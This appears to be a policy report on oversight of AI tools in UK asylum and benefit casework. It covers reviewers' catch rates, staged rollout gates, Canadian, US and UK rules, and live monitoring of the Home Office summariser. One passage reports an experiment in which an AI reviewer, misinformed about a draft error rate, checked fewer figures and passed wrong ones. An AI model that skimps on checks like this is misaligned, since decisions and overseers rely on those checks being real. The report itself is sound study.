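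The child protection trial shows that human review can work, though Green is right that putting an official in the process doesn't guarantee it. The workers in the trial had the details of the new allegation, which the score did not include. An asylum official who uses a summary also has an independent source, the transcript, but it helps only if the official reads it.

### Rare errors

Reviewers find it harder to spot something they seldom see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people sorted items while the researchers varied how common the target was. People missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one condition where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them.

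A tool with a 1% error rate would give officials far less practice than that, so *c* would fall. Officials may also raise fewer false alarms, as the participants did when errors were rare, so *w* could fall too. If *c* dropped to 30% and *w* to 0.5%, review would raise the error rate slightly, from 1% to 1.2%, while the authority still described it as a safeguard.

Officials' beliefs about the tool may matter as much as its real error rate. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with AI reviewers that checked short financial briefs against company filings. When he told a reviewer that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may behave differently, but an office that tells its staff a tool is 99%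 accurate should be sure of the figure.

### If time is saved, what went unread?

The barristers who advised Open Rights Group doubted that officials could save time by using summaries and still read everything carefully. Whether officials can do both depends on how much of their review time they spend reading.

Without the tool, an official reviewing a transcript reads it once and spends additional time on other work, such as making notes and finding passages again. An official who still reads everything at the same pace can save at most the time spent on that other work. If the tool saves more than that, the official has read something less carefully or not at all.

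In the ACS pilot, a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 23 minutes less with it. At 250 words a minute, a 15,000-word transcript takes an hour to read, which leaves 12 of the 72 minutes for everything else. To save 23 minutes on a transcript that long, officials would have had to skip or skim at least 11 minutes of reading. A 9,000-word transcript takes only 36 minutes to read, so they could have saved 23 minutes and still read every word. The Home Office could find out which case was more typical by comparing transcript lengths with the times officials logged.

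A summary may also help officials who still read the file. An official who knows from the start that the claim depends on an arrest in March can recognise the relevant details on page 8.

Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. Highlighting the important passages cut their time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, whereas summaries alone neither saved time nor improved the work. This gives some support to the barristers' suggestion of a different kind of tool, one that lists relevant paragraphs.

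To count the time spent on mistakes as well as the time saved, Lijo would divide the minutes a tool saves per case by the extra errors it causes per case. If ACS saved 23 minutes per case and led to one more wrong decision in every hundred cases, the result would be 2,300 minutes, or about 38 hours. The tool would then save work overall only if each extra mistake took officials, lawyers and judges less than 38 hours to correct, on average. This calculation does not include the harm to the applicant.

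His model also shows how quickly hurried checking loses its value. Suppose an error takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same however long the reviewer has been looking. Then the share caught in *V* minutes is

$$c = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not the tool's error rate.) If κ is 20 minutes, a reviewer catches 63% of errors in 20 minutes and 39% in 10. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers make 2% of its correct outputs wrong, halving the checking time to 10 minutes raises the final error rate from 3.7% to 4.9%, close to the 5% it would be without review.

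### Ways to improve review

Five remedies come up often. None has strong evidence from benefit or asylum offices.

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Links to source passages | Experiments with law students | A link can't lead to a fact the summary omits |
| Recording a view before seeing the output | Experiments with imaginary criminal cases | The official has to do most of the work first |
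| Planted test errors | Indirect, from sorting tasks | Officials may come to distrust a good tool |
| Limits on caseload | Patent examiners | More time doesn't ensure more care |
| Random double review | Indirect, from sorting tasks and a simulation | Most cases get no second review |

Links have the most direct support, but every student who used the court tool had them, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the advice. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. Worledge and colleagues accept this for explanations of a model's reasoning, but they cite newer research in which evidence that people could check themselves reduced over-reliance. The distinction makes sense, because a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one, while a reader can check whether a quotation appears on the cited page.

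Links mainly help officials find false statements. To help them find omissions, a tool could shade every part of the transcript that no summary sentence refers to, so that they could read those parts first.

Officials should be less likely to adopt a tool's errors if they record their own view before seeing its output. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had volunteers judge defendants with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed their judgments more when they saw it before making their own. This remedy suits risk scores, since an official can write down a provisional decision and reasons before opening the score. With a summary, the official would have to read the transcript first and then use the summary to check their own notes. That might well improve decisions, but it would lose much of the time the summary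 was meant to save. People who have already recorded a view may also reject good advice, so an office should measure whether this practice prevents more correct changes than wrong ones.

The office could measure *c* directly by planting errors. It would delete facts from some summaries, as in the test of markers, but give those summaries to officials in the normal way. A supervisor would have to supply the correct summary before any decision went out. About 92 planted errors are enough to estimate a catch rate of 60% to within ten percentage points. The tests may also keep officials alert by making errors more common. If the tool errs in 1% of cases and the office plants errors in another 4%, officials will see an error in one case in 20 instead of one in 100.

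Airport security staff face similar tests, with images of fake weapons on their X-ray screens, but nobody appears to have published a trial of planted errors in benefit or asylum work. Planted errors could make officials distrust a reliable tool. Kazim and Tomlinson describe research in which people who saw an automated aid make mistakes stopped trusting even reliable aids, unless someone explained why the mistakes happened. The office should therefore tell officials that it plants errors and, afterwards, which ones it planted.

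Caseload limits protect the time reviewers need for checking. Naito (2026) states in *Flow-by-Flow* that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. He cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents are less likely to be valid.

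A successful pilot can create the same time pressure. Ten officials who each have 30 hours a week to review transcripts can handle 250 cases a week at 72 minutes each. If the tool cuts this to 49 minutes and managers raise the target to 367 cases, officials no longer have time to read a difficult transcript in full. The office should base its targets on how long careful reading takes, and not raise them to reflect time saved until it knows how the error rate has changed. But time alone isn't enough. Kazim and Tomlinson note that heavy workloads increase automation bias, and that very undemanding work can do so too.

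In random double review, a second official decides a random sample of cases again from the original file, without seeing the tool's output or the first decision. If the office reviews 10% of cases this way and the second official catches half the remaining errors in them, the overall error rate falls only from 3.9% to about 3.7%. The main benefit is that the office learns how often the first official missed the tool's errors or replaced its correct outputs with wrong ones.

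The second review should cover cases where the tool raised no concern. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated two ways of reviewing American food benefit cases. Reviewing only the cases that AI flagged succeeded in 21 jurisdictions, even when reviewers corrected every real error among them. Adding ordinary review succeeded in 24, even when reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors among the flagged cases, because ordinary review could find errors that the AI had missed.

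The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also affects how many errors they catch. In the sorting experiments, adding people and taking the majority view did not reduce misses in the condition where individuals missed more than half the targets. If each of three reviewers independently misses 55% of errors, the majority misses about 57%. If an objection from either of two such reviewers is enough to reopen a case, they miss only about 30%, but raise more false alarms. One objection should be enough to reopen a refusal, because a false alarm adds an hour of reading while a miss could send someone into danger.

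## Extend the tool's use in stages

An authority can introduce a tool in stages, starting with the use that would do least harm if the tool turned out to be bad and extending that use as results come in. Most government software already goes from pilot to rollout. In the staged model, the authority also writes down in advance the test that the tool must pass before each extension and the result that would reverse the extension.

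### Trust and reliance

Williams, who studied the rules on AI in New York's courts, separates *trust*, an attitude towards a tool, from *reliance*, which means acting on its output. Officials may trust a bad summariser because its summaries are fluent, or distrust a good one because of a scandal in another department. Their reliance is appropriate if they accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. An office can measure how often they do each, much as it can measure the catch rate and the spoiling rate described in the last section. The survey in the ACS pilot measured only trust.

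American legal ethics already has a version of this staged approach. According to Williams, the American Bar Association lets lawyers check a tool's output less thoroughly when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". He complains that such testing hardly exists. New York's courts and bar associations ask for error rates and lists of tools not to use, but rely on training, checklists and review when they can't get them. The court system's technology division approves tools only as safe to run, and a benefit office could easily mistake that kind of approval for evidence that a tool suits a particular task.

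### Four stages

An office's plan might look like this:

| Stage | What the office must show first | Who signs | What sends the tool back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | On marked past cases, including difficult ones, errors are within the limits | Head of testing | Too many critical errors on live cases |
| Advice to a few officers, while a second official checks every case | 95% confidence that critical errors are below 2% | Senior official for casework, after an independent review | Officers miss too many planted errors, or critical errors exceed the limit |
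| Advice to all officers | Wrong decisions exceed the rate without the tool by no more than a stated margin, overall and in each large group | Head of the department | Random double review finds too many wrong decisions, or the supplier changes the model |
| Automatic approval of simple cases | Few enough ineligible people in a random sample of the cases the tool would approve | Head of the department, who publishes the reasons | Too many wrongful grants among approved cases |

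A tool that fails goes back at least one stage and has to qualify again. If a supplier replaces the model behind a summariser, the office could return to shadow running for a few weeks while officials work from the transcripts.

Not every tool should reach the last stage. A summariser, for example, makes no recommendations, so it has nothing to approve. Canada's visa triage already works at the last stage for eligibility.

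### A gate in numbers

Suppose the office requires 95% confidence that critical errors are below 2% before any officer sees the output. By the formula for clean samples, 149 random cases without a critical error are enough. The office can allow for an error or two if it marks more cases:

| Critical errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a tool with a 0.5% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
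| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |

All three versions of the test are equally likely to fail a tool at the 2% limit. The larger versions are more likely to pass a good tool, which would fail the 149-case test more than half the time.

A 2% limit would be too loose for a summariser in full use, but it's defensible for a stage in which a second official checks every case against the transcript. The office can then tighten the limit. To show an error rate below 0.5% before giving the tool to all officers, it would need 598 cases without an error, and it could count those from the earlier stage if neither the tool nor the caseload had changed.

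These gates needn't take long. The Home Office's quality staff marked 3,040 asylum decisions in a year, and at that pace they could mark 149 in under three weeks. Separate gates for ten languages would take about six months in total.

### Testing until the tool passes

A manager whose tool fails the test will want to try again, but with enough attempts a tool that should fail can pass by chance, and the batch it passes will look like proof that it works. If the office draws a fresh batch of 149 cases each time, a tool with a 2% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing each batch, a 22% chance of passing at least one of five, and a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

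Adding cases to the same sample causes a similar problem. Suppose the office plans to pass the tool if 149 cases contain no errors, but extends the sample to 236 cases when it finds one error and to 313 when it finds another. Each rule is sound if the office chooses it in advance, but using them one after another passes a tool with a 2% error rate about 9% of the time, nearly twice the intended risk. With no limit on extensions, such a tool would eventually pass.

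*Sequential tests* solve this by allowing the office to look at the results after every case. Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. To compare an acceptable error rate of 0.5% with an unacceptable one of 2%, the office would keep a running score:

1. Start the score at 1.
2. After a case without a critical error, multiply it by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015.
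3. After a case with a critical error, multiply it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25.
4. Pass the tool if the score reaches 20, and fail it if the score drops to 0.2.

After *n* cases with *k* critical errors,

$$\text{score} = \left(\frac{0.995}{0.98}\right)^{n-k} \times 0.25^{\,k}$$

The score is how many times more probable the results are at an error rate of 0.5% than at 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the average score after the next case equals the present score, since 0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in twenty, whenever he chooses to stop. The same limit holds at error rates above 2%, where the game is worse than fair. By the same reasoning in reverse, a tool with a 0.5% error rate has at most a one-in-five chance of failing.

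Checking results during the test requires more cases. A tool with no errors passes after 198 cases, instead of 149 in the fixed test. It needs 290 cases with one error and 382 with two, compared with 236 and 313 in the fixed tests. But a bad tool can fail early, because the test ends in failure if the second critical error comes within the first 78 cases.

The office still has to draw the cases at random and set all these numbers before it starts. The test also doesn't protect against a supplier who keeps submitting new versions, because each repair may remove the fault that markers found without lowering the overall error rate. An office that expects to test up to five versions could raise the pass mark from 20 to 100, so that the chance of any of five bad versions passing is at most 5%. A version without errors would then need 304 cases to pass.

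### Canada: requirements by impact level

The most detailed rules for moving a tool into use are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

Canada's rules sensibly begin to apply when a tool's output contributes to real decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts a system in a test environment if nobody uses its results in decisions about real clients, which would normally cover shadow running. A pilot that contributes to real decisions counts as production, so the directive applies as soon as a few officers see the tool's advice. The guide also expressly covers summaries that help officers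 determine eligibility, so a department would find it harder to treat a summariser as mere preparation in Canada than under the EU's AI Act.

Before launch, the department has to complete the scored questionnaire that put the visa triage at impact level 2 of 4. It does so once at the start of the design phase and again before production, and updates the answers when the system's functions or scope change. The level determines the rest:

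| | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside experts who must review the system | None at level 1, at least one at level 2 | At least one | At least two |
| Final decision | The software may make it | A human | A human |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The approvals for levels 1 and 2 come from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments; the 2023 text required no approvals at those levels. The draft also added accuracy to what departments must test and required them to record every time an official overrides the system. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says the department must publish the experts' review, or a plain-language summary, before the system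 goes into production. It suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

The risk questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* carry 169 points. Questions about effects on people and the environment account for at most 52 (31%), slightly fewer than those about data. A system with the worst possible effects would therefore reach only impact level 2 unless it also scored points on other questions.

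Good safeguards can also lower the score. A project with 98 risk points scores 58%, which is level 3. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% of the risk score. That leaves 83 points, or 49%, which is level 2, where a human doesn't have to make the final decision.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no points, but not for questions about risk, where a department that has investigated less may face lighter requirements.

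### The United States: tests, waivers and a duty to stop

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these rules to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The Biden administration turned that work into its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and then into a memo for agencies. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept a list of minimum practices.

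That replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), applies the practices to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Human oversight doesn't take a tool out of this category. Before deployment, the agency must

- test the tool in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes,
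- assess its impact, including how its benefits compare with existing processes,
- have someone in the agency who did not help develop it review the assessment, and
- obtain the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

Afterwards the agency must monitor the tool, train the staff who use it and give affected people access to a timely human review. Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this for their high-impact tools. They must stop using any that don't comply, and must have a plan to discontinue a tool that isn't performing "at an appropriate level". This is the clearest duty in any of the three countries to reduce a tool's use.

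The memo also allows exceptions. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency should still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The American rules are therefore weakest at the pilot stage, where Canada's begin. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A manager with a long queue of applications might think testing is such an impediment. The officer must recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary, so outsiders can at least see the justification.

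OMB encourages agencies to let the official accountable for a programme's results accept the risk. That official knows the work best but also gains the most from a shorter queue. An agency could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring a second signature from someone without a processing target.

The definition of AI excludes software that follows only rules written by people, but Canada's directive covers such software when it replaces or assists human judgment. Fixed rules can do as much damage as learned ones. The Australian system, for example, went on cancelling job seekers' payments after the law changed.

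### Britain: principles and a register

The UK Government's AI Playbook (2025) sets out ten principles for departments. Departments should fully test a product before deployment, check it regularly in use, monitor it for drift and have people validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. A later short version, in an archived copy from July 2026, says that people "must validate all high-risk decisions". UK Government guidance otherwise changed little on this point. The Playbook recommends a review board but does not set impact levels or a point at which a department must stop.

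Britain also has a public register of algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. UK Government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* requires departments to publish a record, or show how they plan to, for tools that significantly influence decisions with public impact. Version 2.1 of UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* includes a field for the tool's phase, from "idea" to "retired". American agencies similarly classify each AI use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

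By the end of 2025, the government had published records for all the in-scope tools that departments had identified by March of that year. The register held 125 records when OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* described it. A UK Government policy paper names the Home Office among the departments that must publish records for relevant tools they are using, but Alsherif and Deen found neither of the Home Office's asylum tools on the register in June 2026. One of them, the search tool APS, reached all units in July 2025, after the March cutoff, so the government could meet its target without publishing a record for it.

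Alsherif and Deen also report that the Home Office, in answer to a parliamentary question, confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles for the two tools. Its explanation referred to the pilots, which ran in 2024, before the Playbook existed. But the government had published an earlier framework for generative AI in January 2024, and both rollouts came after the Playbook. In a staged process, the rollout is a new decision and has to meet the rules in force at the time.

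### No government sets the number

| | Canada | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilots on real cases | Full rules apply | Largely exempt | Principles apply |
| Review from outside the project | Published expert review from level 2 | Reviewer inside the agency | Review board recommended |
| Duty to stop | Corrective action | Yes, if the tool does not comply or its risks can't be reduced | None in the ten principles |
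| Permitted error rate | None | None | None |

The gap in the last row is understandable because the same rules cover fraud scores, visa triage and many other tools, and no single percentage would suit them all. But a government could require each department to choose its own limits, publish them before the pilot and report the results against them. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a British cross-government framework, would be a good place for this requirement because it is meant to set a minimum baseline of testing that departments can adapt. Without a limit, a department can complete every assessment without ever defining what would count as failure. Williams's criticism of New York's courts applies here too, although Canada's published reviews at least give outsiders something to examine.

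### Backlogs push tools forward

Managers have strong reasons to extend a tool and few to withdraw it. A shorter queue shows up in next month's figures, while wrongful refusals may take a year to reach a tribunal and wrongful grants may never be discovered.

Withdrawing the tool also becomes harder with time. The last section's ten officials could review 250 transcripts a week without a summariser. With one, seven of them can do the same work, so the office lets three leave. If the tool later fails a check, the manager deciding whether to suspend it knows that the remaining seven can review only 175 transcripts a week without it, and that the backlog would grow by 75 every week.

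An office can make a tool easier to withdraw by giving each permission an expiry date. If nobody renews the permission with fresh evidence after, say, twelve months, the tool drops back a stage. The office should also keep enough trained staff to work without the tool, at least until the last gate. This reduces the savings, but they are worth little if the office can never switch the tool off. Someone outside the department, such as an inspector, could have the power to suspend the tool. These measures don't remove the pressure to keep a tool, and a determined department could still renew its permission on weak evidence.

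### Easy cases and hard ones

Pilots tend to begin with simple cases and willing staff. Suppose a tool makes critical errors in 0.2% of routine cases and 10% of difficult ones. It has a 74% chance of making no critical errors in a pilot of 149 routine cases. If the office then extends it to a caseload in which 30% of cases are difficult, its critical error rate will be 3.1%, well over the limit it appeared to meet.

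The remedy is to match confidence to each task instead of to the tool as a whole, which Williams calls by the human-factors term *functional specificity*. Passing a gate should therefore extend the tool's use only to the kind of case that the office tested. The Government of Canada lists a change in the client population as an example of a modification that requires a new assessment. Its examples don't include giving the tool to many more officers, but this can also change the results, because the first users are often the most careful and best trained.

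An office may never collect 149 examples of a rare kind of case. It then has no statistical basis for using the tool on those cases, and officials should keep deciding them without it.

### Applicants pay for the learning period

Shadow running harms nobody directly, but once officers see the output, people in the queue bear the risk of a test that mostly benefits those who apply later. If a pilot covers 2,000 decisions and the tool raises the rate of wrong decisions from 6% to 8%, it causes about 40 more mistakes. The people affected didn't volunteer, and in an asylum office some of those mistakes could send someone into danger.

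OMB's pilot exemption partly addresses this by requiring agencies, when possible, to let people opt in or out with enough notice to make an informed choice. According to Alsherif and Deen, British asylum applicants don't learn that officials are using AI. Applicants who are better informed or have lawyers may opt out more often, which would make the test group less representative of the caseload. An opt-out may still be worth the loss of precision. Having a second official decide every pilot case from the original file before the letter goes out would protect applicants more reliably.

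Delay harms people as well. If a tool would cut wrong decisions from 6% to 5%, an office that makes 10,000 decisions a month makes 100 avoidable mistakes each month it waits. This is a good reason to test quickly, with sequential tests and enough markers. It doesn't justify skipping the test, because until the test is done nobody knows whether the tool would prevent those 100 mistakes.

### Should governments ban AI from immigration decisions?

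Some campaigners oppose even gradual extension. While the EU was negotiating its AI Act, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition of rights groups asked for bans on several uses in migration, including automated risk assessments and profiling. Lawmakers instead classed most such tools as high-risk, which allows their use under certain conditions.

The British demand is narrower and would let the tools return under certain conditions. Alsherif and Deen want the Home Office to suspend ACS and APS immediately, publish its assessments of their effects on privacy and equality, add both tools to the register and provide remedies for affected applicants. They also want the borders inspector to investigate, and civil society to have a say before any future deployment. Their conditions don't include an error limit either, so the Home Office could meet most of them with a tool that still leaves out crucial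 facts.

The argument for a ban doesn't depend on AI being worse than officials. It depends on who would run the stages. A gate protects applicants only if the department marks honestly, publishes the result and withdraws a tool that fails, while a large backlog gives it every reason not to. The people affected are often abroad or afraid, can't vote and may never learn that a tool was involved. A ban is easier to enforce than a promise to stop at the right moment. The asylum summariser supports this argument, since the Home Office extended it after specialists had rejected 9% of its summaries in the pilot. (Whether it would have failed a 2% gate is unknown, because the Home Office hasn't said how many of the faults were critical. If more than about two in nine of the pilot's rejected summaries had critical errors, the rate was above 2%.)

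Opponents of a ban can argue that it would not reduce officials' own mistakes. It would also stop tools whose only direct effect is to help applicants, such as one that approves simple cases and never refuses anyone. And it might not end the use of AI. Inspectors found asylum staff already using ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately, and such use may increase, without tests or records, if a department forbids official tools but doesn't reduce the workload.

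"AI" is a poor term for defining what a ban covers. A ban using OMB's definition would exempt rule-based software no matter how badly it affected people, while a broad definition could prohibit even a search engine for country reports.

A ban on particular tasks would be easier to defend. If a tool finds passages in a transcript, markers can establish the right answers and the office can require the tool to pass a gate. But nobody can assemble 149 cases with known answers to test a tool that scores whether an applicant is lying or predicts whether she will be persecuted. Such a tool can't pass the first gate, so a strict version of the staged model leads to the same result as the campaign for a ban. The result is also the same for the asylum summariser for now, because the staged model would send it back to shadow running until the Home Office publishes results that meet a stated limit.

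## Check the tool while it is in use

A tool that passes every test can still get worse later. A new war may bring applicants whose accounts differ from earlier ones, the supplier may replace the model, or officials may stop opening the transcripts. An office will notice only if it keeps checking the tool's output for errors.

The Home Office's asylum summariser, ACS, now has some results from live use. It went into operation on 27 April 2026. In an answer to Parliament the next day, Norris said that the arrangements for evaluating it and collecting feedback were still "being set out". (In another answer on the same day, Norris said that ACS was not yet operational.)

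### The first 203 summaries

Between April and July, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. According to Illingworth, 139 passed and 45 failed. The published figures don't account for the other 19, which affect the failure rate:

| Assumption about the 19 | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| All passed | 22% |
| They don't count | 24% |
| All failed | 32% |

The usual figure is 22%. If the 203 were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 17% to 28%.

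Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review. Specialists had reviewed 56 of these, and 30 failed again. At least 11 of the 56 must have been flagged without failing the first check. If those 11 were among the unexplained 19, eight would remain unexplained.

Open Rights Group also reports a failure rate of 15% (30 out of 203), according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. This rate is probably too low, because second reviewers could clear summaries that had wrongly failed but never saw most of those that had passed. If they had failed one in ten of the 139 passes, the total would be back at 44, or 22%.

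Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* criticises the Home Office for checking just 0.3% of the summaries. That percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000 summaries, from four months at 17,515 cases a month. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the actual number of summaries, which may be much lower because ACS operated for only about three of those months, and only about 9,700 people a month received an initial decision in the year to June.

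A random sample of 203 gives nearly the same interval whether it comes from 10,000 summaries or 70,000, so checking a low percentage of summaries doesn't make the estimate unreliable. But it does mean specialists can correct very few of the faults. If ACS wrote 20,000 summaries and 22% were faulty, officials received about 4,400 faulty ones and the specialists found 45.

### Omissions on the marking form

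The specialists' form has five criteria, but only two can make a summary fail. A summary fails if the marker judges it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gives it 2 or less for factual consistency. Markers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score can't make the summary fail.

Suppose a summary describes an applicant's family, journey and political party correctly but omits her arrest. It does well on consistency because everything in it agrees with the transcript, and it passes if the marker also finds it useful for getting to know the case. A stricter marker could decide that a summary without the arrest isn't useful, so whether the omission leads to a failure depends on what each marker means by "useful".

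The rule is easier to defend if officials read the whole transcript and use the summary only to navigate it. But leaving out the arrest should still be enough to fail a summary, because the omission can give officials the wrong idea of the claim before they start reading. The specialists have already scored relevance, so the Home Office could publish those scores and recalculate the failure rate without marking anything again.

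### Is ACS worse than in the pilot?

In the Home Office pilot, specialists rejected 9% of summaries. Chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise to 22%. If the 9% came from about 334 summaries, the number of cases officials logged with the tool, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in ten thousand comparisons.

However, the pilot and the new form use different marking rules. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. Under the new form, a summary doesn't fail for missing information alone, which should lower the failure rate, but an accurate summary can fail for not being useful, which should raise it. Nobody outside the department can tell which effect is larger.

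The Home Office also hasn't explained how specialists chose the 203 summaries. They may have concentrated on long or difficult interviews. Officials' complaints can't explain much of the increase, because the feedback inbox received only seven reports. Even if the sample included all seven reported summaries and they all failed, 38 of the other 196 (19%) failed too.

The two percentages therefore don't prove that ACS has got worse. The Home Office could find out by mixing some of the pilot's summaries with recent ones and having the same specialists mark them all on the same form, without telling them which are which.

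### Seven reports in four months

Officials can report a bad summary only through the inbox, and Illingworth rightly treats the seven reports as evidence about the inbox rather than about the summaries. If 4,400 summaries were faulty, officials reported fewer than one in 600 of them.

An official can report a fault only after noticing it, which usually means comparing the summary with the transcript. The pilot summaries gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the technology simple. The applicant would be more likely to notice a missing fact, but she never sees the summary and can correct only the record of her interview.

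A system can seem far more accurate than it is when staff have no proper way to report errors. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced another system, Helios, which holds watchlist information for border officers, without a proper way to report wrong records. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to a team that could no longer correct records. The department added a temporary reporting system a year later. By March 2026 staff had reported more than 6,500 incidents, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, and about 5,000 incorrect records had been removed.

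An office can measure what share of faulty summaries officials report to its inbox. If markers find 40 faulty summaries in a random sample and officials had reported two of them, the share is about 5%.

### Random samples and targeted ones

To measure the error rate, the office needs a random sample of everything the tool produces. To find particular faults, it can add a targeted sample of cases that look risky, such as very long interviews, applicants from a country where a war has just begun, or refusals that a judge has overturned. It must report the results of the two samples separately, because the targeted sample is likely to have a higher error rate than the whole caseload.

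Results by nationality and language need extra cases. If speakers of a language make up 5% of applicants, a random sample of 300 summaries will include only about 15 of them. The office can check more of theirs, but must then weight the results. Suppose markers check 150 summaries for this language and find 18 faults, and check 150 for all other languages and find three. The plain total is 21 out of 300, or 7%. But the first group is only 5% of the caseload, so the overall rate is

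$$0.05 \times 12\% + 0.95 \times 2\% = 2.5\%$$

The 2.5% might be within the office's limit, but the 12% surely isn't. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) reports that the Home Office's own tests of facial age estimation, a different tool, found worse performance for some groups, notably Africans. For ACS, the department has published neither its equality assessments nor live results by group.

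An office that compares 20 groups will probably find one that looks unusually bad by chance. It should draw a fresh sample from that group and suspend the tool there if the second result is also bad.

### Control charts

If an office marks 300 random summaries every month, the number of faults will vary even if nothing has changed. Factories have used *control charts* since the 1920s to tell such variation from a real change. The office plots each month's fault rate and investigates if it exceeds

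$$p_0 + 3\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

Here *p*₀ is the normal rate and *n* is the size of the monthly sample. With a normal rate of 2% and 300 summaries, the limit is 4.4%, so 14 faults in a month would set off the alarm.

A small but lasting rise may stay below that limit for a long time. A running score, which statisticians call a *CUSUM*, finds it sooner by adding up months that are each only slightly bad:

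1. Start the score at 0.
2. Each month, add the number of faults and subtract 9.
3. If the result is negative, set the score back to 0.
4. Investigate if the score reaches 6.

Suppose the office finds 10, 12 and 11 faults in three successive months. None of these counts would exceed the monthly limit, but the score rises from 1 to 4 to 6, so the office investigates.

| True fault rate | Average wait with the monthly limit | Average wait with the running score |
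|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | About 300 months | Over 350 months |
| 3% | 14 months | 9 months |
| 4% | 3 months | Just under 3 months |

The top row gives the time until a false alarm. The 3% row is less reassuring, because even with the running score the office would use a tool with 50% more faults for most of a year before an alarm. Larger samples would shorten the wait, but ACS's specialists checked fewer than 70 summaries a month.

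A tool's failure rate can be stable on a control chart and still be too high. If the Home Office used the current 22% as the chart's normal rate, a tool that kept failing at that rate would rarely trigger the alarm. The normal rate should therefore be the one the tool achieved when the office approved it, provided that rate was within the limit.

After an alarm, the office has to find the cause. Running the tool every month on a fixed set of marked transcripts helps. If the results on this set get worse, the software has probably changed, whether or not the supplier announced it. If they stay the same while the live results get worse, a change in the cases is more likely. The markers may also have become stricter, which the office can check by slipping a few old summaries into each batch.

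### Testing again after a change

Some changes are known in advance, and the office shouldn't wait for an alarm before responding to them. OpenAI has said it will retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which relays WIRED's reporting. Open Rights Group identifies the Home Office's model as GPT-4o, which the department gets through Microsoft, so the date may not apply to its version. Once the model changes, the 203 checks will apply to a tool that officials no longer use.

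After the model or prompt changes, the office should run the old and new versions several times each on the same transcripts, because a language model's output can vary between runs. Markers should look closely at the summaries that have become worse, even if the overall error rate is the same. The new version might correct 12 faulty summaries out of 300 and introduce errors into 12 others, perhaps all from applicants who speak the same language.

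A new policy can make correct answers wrong even if the software stays the same. If the Home Office decides that a city is no longer safe for a certain group, a summariser that leaves out where the applicant has relatives may now be omitting a crucial fact. Specialists would need to rewrite the affected questions and answers in their test of APS, the policy search tool, then check that the tool no longer gives the old advice.

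Norris told Parliament in April that the Home Office logs every question officials ask APS. His successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that specialists had stopped testing the tool by August, according to Electronic Immigration Network. Officials still use APS, and its answers depend on country notes that the department revises. Specialists could easily draw a random sample of real questions from the logs each month for testing.

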